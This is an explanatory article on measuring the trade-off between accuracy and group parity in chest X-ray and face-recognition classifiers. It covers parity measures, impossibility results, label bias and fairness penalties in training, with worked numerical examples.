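# Accuracy and group parity in medical-image and face-recognition classifiers: measuring and judging the trade-off

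## The classifiers, the groups and the measures

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns labels to pictures. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of simple calculations. These calculations depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. Researchers have built such classifiers to look for disease in X-rays and other scans. Phone makers, border agencies and police forces use closely related programs to recognise faces.

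These classifiers often work better for some people than for others. A group (or subgroup) consists of people who share a recorded attribute such as sex, age band, race or skin type. A gap is the difference between groups in a stated measure, such as accuracy, and parity means a gap at or near zero. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error and ignores groups. A fairness constraint is a requirement or penalty that pushes the classifier towards parity. It can reduce accuracy because it rules out some models that standard training could choose. How large this loss appears depends heavily on the measure and test images a study uses.

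### From a risk score to a yes or no

A typical chest X-ray classifier comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*. Their 121-layer network takes an X-ray shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one per label: pneumonia, fracture, an enlarged heart and so on. Each number is a risk score. To get a yes or no, the developer picks a threshold and counts every score at or above it as a yes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gave each label its own threshold, the one with the highest F1 score on a set of images kept aside for such choices. (F1 combines the share of ill patients that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right.)

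With a lower threshold, a classifier catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* that the choice of threshold depends on what the classifier is for and on the clinician's preferences.

One of the 14 labels, "no finding", means that the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is therefore an ill person declared healthy, while a false positive for "pneumonia" is a false alarm. Two papers' false positive rates are comparable only if the same answer counts as positive in both.

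*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two public collections of chest X-rays that recur in this research. MIMIC-CXR holds 371,858 images of 65,079 patients, taken at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, and researchers can link many of them to race and insurance type. CheXpert holds about 224,000 images of some 65,000 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017.

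In both datasets, the "true" labels come mostly from software that reads the radiologist's written report, and this software makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a check against radiologists' own labels in which it reached an F1 score of only 54.3% for "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR. Part of a classifier's apparent error, or of an apparent gap between groups, may therefore come from errors in the labels.

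### Three tasks with faces

"Face recognition" is used for three different tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, and notes that vendors sometimes use the label "facial recognition" to market tools that never match identities.

Verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and comparing the two templates gives a similarity score. In the scheme Grother (2026) sets out in *Face Recognition* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a score above a threshold means "same person", and the system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy. A false positive in verification is a match between photos of two different people.

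Identification takes one photo, the probe, and searches a gallery of known people for it. The gallery can hold millions of people. Grother demonstrated recent algorithms by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with photos of himself from other years. A common measure is rank-1 accuracy, the share of probes whose closest gallery photo shows the right person.

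Attribute prediction determines whether a face has a given attribute, such as whether it wears glasses, is smiling, or belongs to a man or a woman, without identifying the person. Statistically, this is the same problem as classifying chest X-rays. The classifier produces a score, and a threshold converts that score into a yes or no that is right or wrong.

The three tasks are easy to confuse, partly because researchers run them on the same photos. The most common set, CelebA, has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each labeled with 40 yes/no attributes, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). It came from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), a paper on attribute prediction. But *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses CelebA for identification, and counts a "true positive" whenever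 the nearest photo shows the right celebrity. An accuracy of 90% on CelebA can therefore mean that 90% of attribute predictions were correct or that 90% of photos were matched to the right person. The task also limits the choice of parity measure, because several of the measures below need a yes/no answer and identification gives a name.

### Counting errors in two groups

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B for one disease, using the same threshold for everyone. The numbers are invented.

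| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, classifier answers yes (true positives, TP) | 160 | 60 |
| Ill, classifier answers no (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy, classifier answers yes (false positives, FP) | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy, classifier answers no (true negatives, TN) | 720 | 820 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN). It is 880 / 1,000 = 0.88 in both groups. The classifier misses 40 patients and raises 80 false alarms in each group.

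The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of ill people that the classifier catches, TP / (TP + FN). It is 160 / 200 = 0.80 for Group A and 60 / 100 = 0.60 for Group B. An ill person in Group B is therefore twice as likely to go undetected. The equal accuracies don't show this difference, because both groups have 40 misses but Group B has half as many ill people. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people who get a false alarm, FP / (FP + TN). It is 80 / 800 = 0.10 for Group A and 80 / 900 = 0.089 for Group B. Some papers instead report the complements, the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR).

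Each parity measure asks for equality in one or more of these quantities.

| Parity measure | What must hold | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | accuracy(A) = accuracy(B) | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | 0.20 and 0.011 |
| Demographic parity | share of yes answers(A) = share of yes answers(B) | 0.10 |

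Equal opportunity usually concerns the true positive rate, though a study of "no finding" may apply it to the false positive rate because false positives are the harmful errors there. Demographic parity, which Cherepanova and colleagues call disparate impact, does not depend on who is ill. The classifier flags 24% of Group A and 14% of Group B. Even if it satisfied equalized odds by catching 80% of the ill and wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy in both groups, it would flag 24% of Group A and 17% of Group B, because illness is rarer in Group B.

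A gap of zero is also compatible with bad results. One way to equalise the true positive rates is to miss 40 more patients in Group A, which brings its rate down to 0.60 and helps nobody in Group B. This is levelling down. Max-min (or minimax) fairness avoids rewarding it by dropping the demand for equality and looking only at worst-group performance, the result for whichever group does worst. Among the available classifiers h it picks the one that achieves

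max over h of [ min over groups g of performance(h, g) ].

In practice, nobody knows the lowest worst-group error a classifier can achieve, so Zhang and colleagues call one classifier fairer than another if its worst-group error is lower.

With more than two groups, "the gap" needs a further definition. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues compare each group's true positive rate with the median over all groups and report the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. That difference tends to grow with the number of groups, especially when some are small, so a gap across six racial groups is not directly comparable to a gap between two sexes.

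### Measures that use the score itself

AUC, also written AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUC = P(score of a positive case > score of a negative case),

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Take two ill patients with scores 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy ones with 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, the ill patient scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75.

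AUC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. Adding 0.1 to all four scores above leaves the AUC at 0.75, but raises the true positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.5 to 1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real patients, using MIMIC-CXR test images. Under standard training, AUC for "no finding" did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, but at a fixed threshold the classifier labeled ill Black patients as healthy more often than ill White patients. A paper that reports only AUC gaps can miss this kind of disparity.

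Calibration concerns whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Among all patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% should turn out to have the disease. Within every group g, perfect calibration requires

P(ill, given score s and group g) = s.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, is calculated by sorting patients into bins by score and averaging the difference between each bin's mean score and its observed share of positives, giving more weight to bins with more patients. If a classifier is poorly calibrated for one group, the same score threshold corresponds to a different real risk for that group than for others.

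### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their images into three parts. They fit the network's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose settings, including the threshold, the strength of any fairness penalty and when to stop training. They measure the final result on the test set, and that result is trustworthy only if nobody has used the test set to make choices. An external test uses images from a hospital or collection that played no part in training; papers call such data out-of-distribution.

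The same person should not appear in both the training and test data. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore split the X-rays so that no patient is in two sets, and the standard CelebA split puts roughly 8,000 celebrities in training and 1,000 each in validation and test. In the face experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues, the validation set has new photos of people from the training set, while the test set has 1,000 people who are not in the training set. Their CheXpert test set is the 234 images that radiologists labelled by hand, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested on 22,274 CheXpert images with automatic labels. People casually call both "the CheXpert test set", but a gap measured on the 234 images is far noisier.

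Performance on training images is a poor guide to performance on new ones, because a deep network has enough freedom to fit nearly all the images it was trained on. Most publicly available face recognition networks have tens of millions of parameters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). Cherepanova and colleagues trained theirs on about 185,000 photos. With so many parameters per image, a network can overfit, which means it fits accidental details of individual pictures that lower the training error but are useless on new images. In Cherepanova and colleagues' CheXpert experiments, standard training reached an AUC of 0.996 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) on the training images of both men and women, but about 0.68 on the validation images. When a classifier makes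 almost no mistakes on the training images, its error rates can differ little between groups, so near-parity on those images is close to automatic.

### How the gaps came to notice

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made the subject widely known, concerned attribute prediction. It tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for IBM's classifier on darker-skinned women. No classifier got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong.

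Buolamwini and Gebru define error rate as one minus the share of positive answers that are right, an odd choice for a headline number. But weighting IBM's four group rates by group size gives its overall error of 12.1%, as expected if the rates are plain shares of misclassified faces, so it is safer to read them that way. The study did not test face recognition, though people often cite it as evidence on the subject. The Federation of American Scientists also points this out, and adds that Microsoft soon sharply improved its results for Black women by balancing its data. Other studies provide evidence on verification, notably NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks how false matches and missed matches vary by age, sex and region of birth.

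Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported in 2020 that their MIMIC-CXR chest X-ray classifier had a respectable average AUC of 0.834 but showed gaps in true positive rate for every attribute they checked. Averaged over the 14 labels, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.072 for sex and 0.226 for race.

Their 2021 study examined the "no finding" label and underdiagnosis, meaning ill patients whom the classifier labels healthy. It analysed three collections, totalling 707,626 images, both together and separately. On MIMIC-CXR, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. These groups also had fewer errors in the other direction, healthy people labelled ill, so the classifier's mistakes for them leaned towards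 "healthy" rather than increasing in both directions.

Even within this one study, which group fares worse depends on the measure. Among patients the classifier labelled healthy, a smaller share of women than men were actually ill, and a smaller share of young patients than old. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute the reversal to how common disease is in each group. Few people under 20 are ill, so a "healthy" label for a young patient is usually right, even if the classifier misses a large fraction of those who are ill.

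More recent models show the same kind of gap. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a model trained on images and text had underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC that differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

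## Choosing a parity measure and working out what it must cost

Enforcing some parity measures lowers the accuracy of even a perfect classifier, while enforcing others lowers accuracy only when the classifier works better for one group than for another. The disease rate in each group and the classifier's current error rates give a rough lower limit on this loss.

### Demographic parity

Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 30% of another group of equal size. A perfect classifier flags 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Demographic parity requires it to flag the same share, p, of both. If p is between 10% and 30%, the classifier must wrongly flag p − 10% of the people in the healthier group and miss 30% − p of those in the other. These two error rates always add up to 20%, and each group is half the population, so overall accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Accuracy falls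 further if p is outside that range.

Within the range, changing p only changes which group the errors occur in. When p is 10%, the classifier misses two thirds of the ill people in the sicker group, and when p is 30%, it raises false alarms for a fifth of the people in the healthier group.

When the groups differ in size, the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a perfect classifier is the smaller group's share of the population times the difference in disease rates. If the smaller group makes up 10% of patients and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. But all the errors fall on the smaller group, whose accuracy drops to 80%.

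*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects to demographic parity because it rules out the perfect classifier. The paper adds that demographic parity doesn't protect people, because a classifier can select accurately in one group and poorly in the other as long as it selects the same share of each. These objections are strong for diagnosis, since many diseases really are more common in some groups. Demographic parity makes more sense when the recorded disease rates are themselves in doubt.

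### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity even when disease rates differ between groups. Enforcing these measures reduces accuracy only when the classifier is imperfect.

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 in Group A and 0.80 in Group B, with a false positive rate of 0.10 in both. Nobody knows how to improve it for Group B. One way to reach equalized odds is to pick 12.5% of Group A at random and replace the classifier's answers for them with a coin that comes up "positive" 10% of the time. Group A's rates become

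true positive rate = 0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.80

false positive rate = 0.875 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.10.

Group A's sensitivity is now 0.80 and its specificity is still 0.90, the same as Group B's. If 20% of each group is ill, Group A's accuracy falls from 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.90 to 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.88, while Group B's stays at 0.88. Among 1,000 people in Group A, the classifier now misses 40 of the 200 who are ill, up from 20, and still raises 80 false alarms.

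At this disease rate, no other reprocessing of the same yes/no answers reaches equalized odds with higher accuracy than the coin, even though using a coin looks perverse. The result is levelling down, which readers can't see from a report of parity unless it also gives each group's results.

Hardt and colleagues state the general rule using each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Under equalized odds, the best achievable curve is the lower of the two groups' curves at every point, and reaching it may require random answers like the coin's. To get better results, a developer has to improve the classifier for whichever group has the lower curve, which Hardt and colleagues count as an advantage of the constraint.

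Equal opportunity is less demanding than equalized odds. Group A can reach a true positive rate of 0.80 by raising its threshold, which requires no random decisions and also reduces its false alarms. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to compare a lender's profits under different rules, assuming the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. One threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The order can change on other data. For instance, demographic parity may reduce accuracy only slightly if disease rates are nearly equal across groups.

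### Calibration and equalized odds conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration in every group generally conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores. This version requires the average score among ill people to be the same in both groups, and likewise among healthy people. A score can meet both requirements only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of each is ill.

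The proof is short. Let r be a group's base rate, x the average score of its healthy members and y the average score of its ill members. In a calibrated score, a share s of the people with score s are ill, so the average score over the whole group must equal r:

(1 − r)x + r·y = r.

With base rates of 10% and 30%, and the same x and y in both groups, this gives

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

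The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations are identical and have other solutions.

For an imperfect classifier the conflict can be large. Suppose the score is calibrated and ill people's scores average 0.6 in both groups. Then healthy people's scores must average 0.04 in the group with a 10% base rate and 0.17 in the group with a 30% base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

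The same difficulty arises with yes/no answers. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups, a positive result is correct 67% of the time in a group where 20% of people are ill, but only 47% of the time in a group where 10% are. A study that enforces equalized odds should therefore also report calibration for each group.

| Measure | Does a perfect classifier satisfy it? | Cost for an imperfect classifier |
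|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Only if disease rates are equal | Tends to grow with the difference in disease rates |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | At least one group may have to leave its most accurate threshold |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No group can do better than the lowest ROC curve allows |
| Calibration in each group | Yes | Little by itself, but it conflicts with equalized odds when disease rates differ |

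The choice of parity measure depends on the harm at stake. Equal opportunity suits a screening tool whose main danger is a missed disease. Equalized odds also covers false alarms. If doctors will use the score as a risk estimate, calibration should probably come first.

### Pooled AUC can change when no group's AUC does

Many papers report the performance lost to parity as a fall in AUC pooled over all patients. This AUC also compares ill people in one group with healthy people in the other, so it depends on how high one group's scores are relative to the other's.

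Suppose Group A has an ill patient with score 0.8 and a healthy one with 0.6, and Group B has an ill patient with 0.5 and a healthy one with 0.3. Each group's AUC is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because Group B's ill patient scores below Group A's healthy one. Adding 0.3 to both scores in Group B raises the pooled AUC to 1 and leaves each group's AUC at 1.

A parity constraint can lower pooled AUC without changing the AUC within either group. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which 88% of one group and 12% of the other are positive. The most accurate score adds a bonus for belonging to the high-rate group, and the best equalized-odds score is the same score without the bonus. By their formulas, pooled AUC is about 0.97 with the bonus and 0.92 without it, while each group's own AUC is 0.92 in both cases. The loss is real because the bonus carried information about disease rates. But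 the ranking of patients within each group is unchanged, and only separate AUCs for the groups would show that.

### Two different Pareto fronts

A Pareto front is the set of models for which one goal cannot improve without loss on another. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness researchers use the term for two different pairs of goals: overall accuracy and the gap between groups, or accuracy on one group and accuracy on the other.

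In the coin example, if the groups are equally large, the coin lowers overall accuracy from 89% to 88% and removes the gap. No reprocessing of the same answers gives equalized odds with a smaller loss of accuracy, so the new classifier is on the front when accuracy is plotted against the gap. When the two groups' accuracies are plotted against each other, the new classifier is not on the front, because the original is more accurate for Group A (90% compared with 88%) and equally accurate for Group B (88%).

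A plot of overall accuracy against the gap between groups can't show whether the worse-served group gained accuracy as the better-served group lost some, which is how people usually picture a fairness trade-off. Satisfying equalized odds doesn't show this either, because a classifier that answers at random or gives everyone the same answer also satisfies it. Zietlow and colleagues found levelling down in trained face classifiers, meaning that the gap narrowed while accuracy fell for every group, and they therefore recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group.

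### How far the cost is inherent

A parity constraint rules out some classifiers, so the best classifier that satisfies it can't beat the best classifier overall, as long as both are evaluated with the same measure on the same data. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out how large the difference is.

For an image x, let η(x) be the probability that the person is ill, and g(x) the probability that the person belongs to a particular group. The most accurate classifier answers "ill" whenever η(x) is above ½. If training also penalises departures from demographic parity, the best classifier answers "ill" whenever

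η(x) − ½ > λ(g(x) − c),

where λ is the penalty weight and c is a constant that depends on the parity measure. The threshold thus moves up or down according to how much the image looks like one from the group. If the classifier knows the group for certain, this amounts to one fixed threshold per group.

Enforcing parity adds expected errors by changing the classifier's answer for some images. Reversing the answer for an image with a 51% chance of disease adds only 0.02 expected errors, while reversing it at 99% adds 0.98. Parity adds few errors when many cases are borderline or when disease has little to do with group membership. Menon and Williamson call the smallest loss of accuracy at each level of parity the fairness frontier. This loss is zero up to the level of parity that the unconstrained classifier already reaches. When parity is measured by the difference between groups in the share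 classified as positive, the loss then rises at a steady or increasing rate. They stress that the problem determines this minimum loss, whatever technique is used.

Their result assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities. A trained network only estimates them, so a constraint may sometimes improve it by accident, for example by reducing overfitting. The result also assumes that the labels are correct, and critics of the trade-off focus on this assumption.

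#### When the labels are wrong

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied label bias, where labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, a classifier that corrects the bias looks less accurate than one that repeats it. To tell whether a classifier was actually less accurate, they needed the true labels, so they simulated the bias. In one experiment they took criminal records labelled by whether people reoffended within two years and treated those labels as true. They picked a sample in which both groups had equal reoffending rates, then corrupted the labels and trained classifiers on them.

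The fairer classifiers were often less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels, as is usually expected. Against the true labels, they were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the amount of corruption. But this result depends on the groups having equal true rates. In the original data, where true rates differed, demographic parity at first lowered accuracy even against the true labels, and raised it only once the label bias was large. Disease rates often differ between groups, so the equal-rates result doesn't settle whether parity would lower accuracy on X-rays.

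Biased image selection can also create a gap in illness rates that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose 20% of people are ill in both groups, but a hospital's collection leaves out half of Group B's healthy people. In the collection, 20% of Group A and 33% of Group B are ill. A perfect classifier would fail demographic parity on these images, and forcing parity would make it less accurate. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that the correct model can show a gap on data with selection bias even if positive rates were equal in the population. Similarly, Wick and colleagues observed that when the training set had selection bias, their constrained classifiers overcorrected and ended up unfair to the other group. Favier and colleagues also show that many patterns of bias could have produced the same data, so someone has to decide from outside knowledge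 which pattern is plausible.

#### When the images are less informative for one group

Even with correct labels, there can be a trade-off between accuracy and parity if the data make disease harder to detect in one group. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the loss of accuracy under equal opportunity to this difference between groups. In their numerical example, each person has a single score, and the scores of negatives and positives in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Positives average 4 in both groups, but negatives average 0 in the well-measured group and 1 in the poorly measured group, so the two curves overlap more in the poorly measured group.

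When positives and negatives are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 97.7% for the well-measured group and 93.3% for the other. The classifier then misses 2.3% of positives in the well-measured group and 6.7% in the other. A developer can equalise the miss rates at 6.7% by raising the well-measured group's threshold, which lowers its accuracy to 96.3%. The developer can instead equalise them at 2.3% by lowering the other group's threshold, which gives that group many more false alarms and lowers its accuracy to 90.9%.

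Dutta and colleagues prove that one can always construct "ideal" data on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. Here it is enough to move the poorly measured group's negatives from 1 to 0. They conclude that researchers should judge accuracy on such data. This is less convincing for a hospital, which has to treat the patients it has. If the labels are biased, some recorded errors are actually correct predictions, but if the measurements are poor, the extra false alarms affect real people, however accurate the classifier is on ideal data.

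Their other, more practical proposal is to collect more information about the group that is hard to classify. This helps whenever the new data contain information about the disease that the existing data lack. In their example, adding a second, weaker measurement raises the poorly measured group's best accuracy from 93.3% to 94.3%. For a patient, the extra information might come from another test or a closer examination.

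The two sides mostly answer different questions. Menon and Williamson describe the smallest loss of accuracy that parity requires for given images and labels. Wick and colleagues ask what happens if the labels are wrong, and Dutta and colleagues ask what happens if the data could be better. A published loss of accuracy is good evidence of a real loss only if the test labels are reliable, and even then better data might reduce it.

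### Label bias in medical images

The effect of biased labels on an image classifier depends partly on whether the network can tell the groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this subgroup separability and measure it by training a network to predict the group from the image. (Dutta and colleagues use "separability" to mean how easily positives can be told from negatives within a group.) Across 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, the AUC ranged from 0.642, for sex in one set of retinal photos, to 0.986, for sex in MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays. For race, recorded as White or non-White, it was 0.936 on CheXpert and 0.951 on MIMIC-CXR.

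If a network can recognise which group a patient belongs to, it can learn one rule for correctly labelled patients and another for mislabelled ones. The harm then falls on the mislabelled group and appears as a gap between groups. If the network can't recognise the group, it has to learn a single rule from the mixed labels, and any harm spreads over everyone, so a parity measure may not detect it.

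To test this, Jones and colleagues relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the altered labels and tested them on the original ones. Where separability was below 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group, probably because only a small share of the images was mislabelled. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. They caution that the original labels may also contain some bias.

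Biased labels do further damage when developers use them to set the threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a network to sort mammograms into low and high breast density. The groups were makes of scanner, which the network could tell apart perfectly. Hologic machines had taken 89% of the roughly 192,000 images. In one experiment, the researchers relabelled 30% of the Hologic patients in the lower of the two dense categories as low density. They then chose the threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate on the validation set, and tested against the original labels.

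| Hologic images | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels throughout | 0.915 | 0.100 |
| Biased training labels, clean validation labels | 0.898 | 0.096 |
| Biased training labels, biased validation labels | 0.518 | 0.012 |

The biased training did little harm when the threshold was set using clean validation labels, but with biased ones the classifier missed almost half of the dense breasts. Some dense breasts in the validation set were labelled as non-dense, so when the network correctly called one of them dense, it was counted as a false positive. To keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10%, the threshold had to rise until the true rate was close to 1%.

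When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled only the images from Fujifilm scanners, which made up under 3% of the total, the true positive rate for those images fell from 0.923 to 0.750, even with clean validation labels. The rate for the Hologic images, which largely determine the threshold, barely changed.

A constraint that relies on biased labels may not repair such gaps. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports results on UTKFace, a collection of face photos, with two levels of added label bias. As the bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy of standard training fell from 0.848 to 0.770, and its gap on a measure labelled "EO" grew from 0.088 to 0.291. Two existing fairness methods, FairBatch and FERM, had gaps at least as large as standard training's at both levels, though the differences were within the spread between runs.

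Stanley and colleagues also divided the mammograms into three random groups that no network could distinguish, and mislabelled images in one group. With biased validation labels, the true positive rate fell from about 0.915 to about 0.827 in all three groups. The gap between the groups stayed close to zero throughout.

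## Changing the training to enforce parity

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's scores are. At each step of training, the computer calculates the loss on a batch of images and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The most common loss for one image is cross-entropy, −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. A score of 0.9 for an ill patient has a loss of 0.105, and a score of 0.6 has a loss of 0.511.

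Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. Parity methods change the quantity minimised, the selection of training images or their labels. The methods below need each person's group during training, but not when classifying a new image.

### A penalty on the difference in loss

The simplest penalty, which Cherepanova and colleagues applied to both X-rays and faces, adds the difference between the two groups' average losses:

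objective = L + α |L(A) − L(B)|.

L is the average loss over everyone, and α is the penalty weight. Setting α to 0 gives standard training. Here is an invented batch of four patients.

| Patient | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Group A, healthy | 0.20 | 0.223 |
| Group B, ill | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Group B, healthy | 0.45 | 0.598 |

The average loss is 0.164 in Group A, 0.554 in Group B and 0.359 overall. The difference between the groups is 0.390, so with α = 1 the objective is 0.359 + 0.390 = 0.749. The next table shows how the objective changes if one patient's score changes.

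| Change | L(A) | L(B) | L | Difference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.164 | 0.554 | 0.359 | 0.390 | 0.749 |
| B's healthy patient falls from 0.45 to 0.25 | 0.164 | 0.399 | 0.282 | 0.235 | 0.517 |
| A's ill patient falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.367 | 0.554 | 0.461 | 0.187 | 0.648 |

Improving Group B's score lowers the objective, as intended. But so does making Group A's score worse, even though nobody benefits and the average loss rises. Some algebra explains why. With equally large groups, and as long as Group B has the higher loss, the objective equals

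(½ − α) L(A) + (½ + α) L(B).

Once α exceeds the share of the batch that belongs to Group A, the better-served group (½ if the groups are equal in size), the weight on Group A's loss is negative, so raising that loss lowers the objective. Cherepanova and colleagues tried α values of 0.5, 1 and 3 for faces, and their main X-ray results use 100. If Group A's loss overtakes Group B's, the weights swap, so a large α mainly keeps the two losses close together, whether they are high or low. The penalty therefore allows levelling down, and whether this occurs depends on how easily the network can improve for Group B.

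A network that fits its training images almost perfectly has a loss near zero for both groups, so the penalty has little effect. Cherepanova and colleagues therefore also tried calculating the penalty on separate images. In the face experiments, they set aside 10% of the training images for this.

### Why loss stands in for accuracy

The developer usually cares about accuracy or AUC, but training penalises the difference in loss because loss is a surrogate, a smooth measure that stands in for them. Accuracy changes in jumps. Moving a score from 0.60 to 0.61 leaves the yes/no answer unchanged, so a tiny shift in the parameters usually has no effect on accuracy and doesn't show which way to adjust them. AUC has the same problem because it changes only when two patients swap places in the ranking.

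The surrogate can overstate or understate the gap in the real measure. In the batch above, a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four patients correctly, and the ill patient scores higher than the healthy one in each group. The gaps in accuracy and AUC are therefore both zero, yet the penalty is 0.390. If the correct answers instead got probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 in Group A, and 0.9 and 0.4 in Group B, both groups would have an average loss of 0.511. The penalty would then be zero, but accuracy would be 100% in Group A and 50% in Group B.

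A penalty on the difference in loss between groups is a particularly weak proxy for the AUC gap, because training can equalise the losses by shifting one group's scores up or down, which leaves each group's AUC unchanged. Cherepanova and colleagues call their penalties "bad proxies" for the AUC gap.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) points out that satisfying a constraint on a surrogate doesn't guarantee that the real constraint holds. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that the discrepancy tends to be larger for surrogates with no upper limit. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one image whose correct answer gets a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, as much as 13 or 14 images at 0.6 combined. A few mislabelled X-rays can therefore make a classifier seem to perform badly on a group.

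A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, limits how much any image can contribute. A steep sigmoid closely resembles a yes/no threshold, but it is almost flat for scores far from the threshold, so those scores barely influence training. Only the real measure can show whether the constraint worked, whichever surrogate a study uses.

### Penalties on predicted probabilities

Padala and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*, built penalties that are closer to the standard parity measures. They replace each yes/no answer with the predicted probability, so a healthy patient with a score of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a false positive. Their equalized-odds penalty, which Cherepanova and colleagues adopted, is

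|FP(A)/n(A) − FP(B)/n(B)| + |FN(A)/n(A) − FN(B)/n(B)|.

FP is the sum of the scores of a group's healthy members, FN is the sum of one minus the score for each of its ill members, and n is the number of people in the group. The penalty weight α multiplies the whole expression.

The formula printed in both papers is flawed because it divides by everyone in the group, whereas a false positive rate divides by the healthy members and a false negative rate by the ill ones. In the invented screening example from the start, with 1,000 people per group, suppose every score is exactly 0 or 1. Each group has 80 false positives and 40 false negatives, so the penalty is zero, even though the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60. When disease rates differ, a developer who wants equalized odds should divide by the number of healthy or ill members instead.

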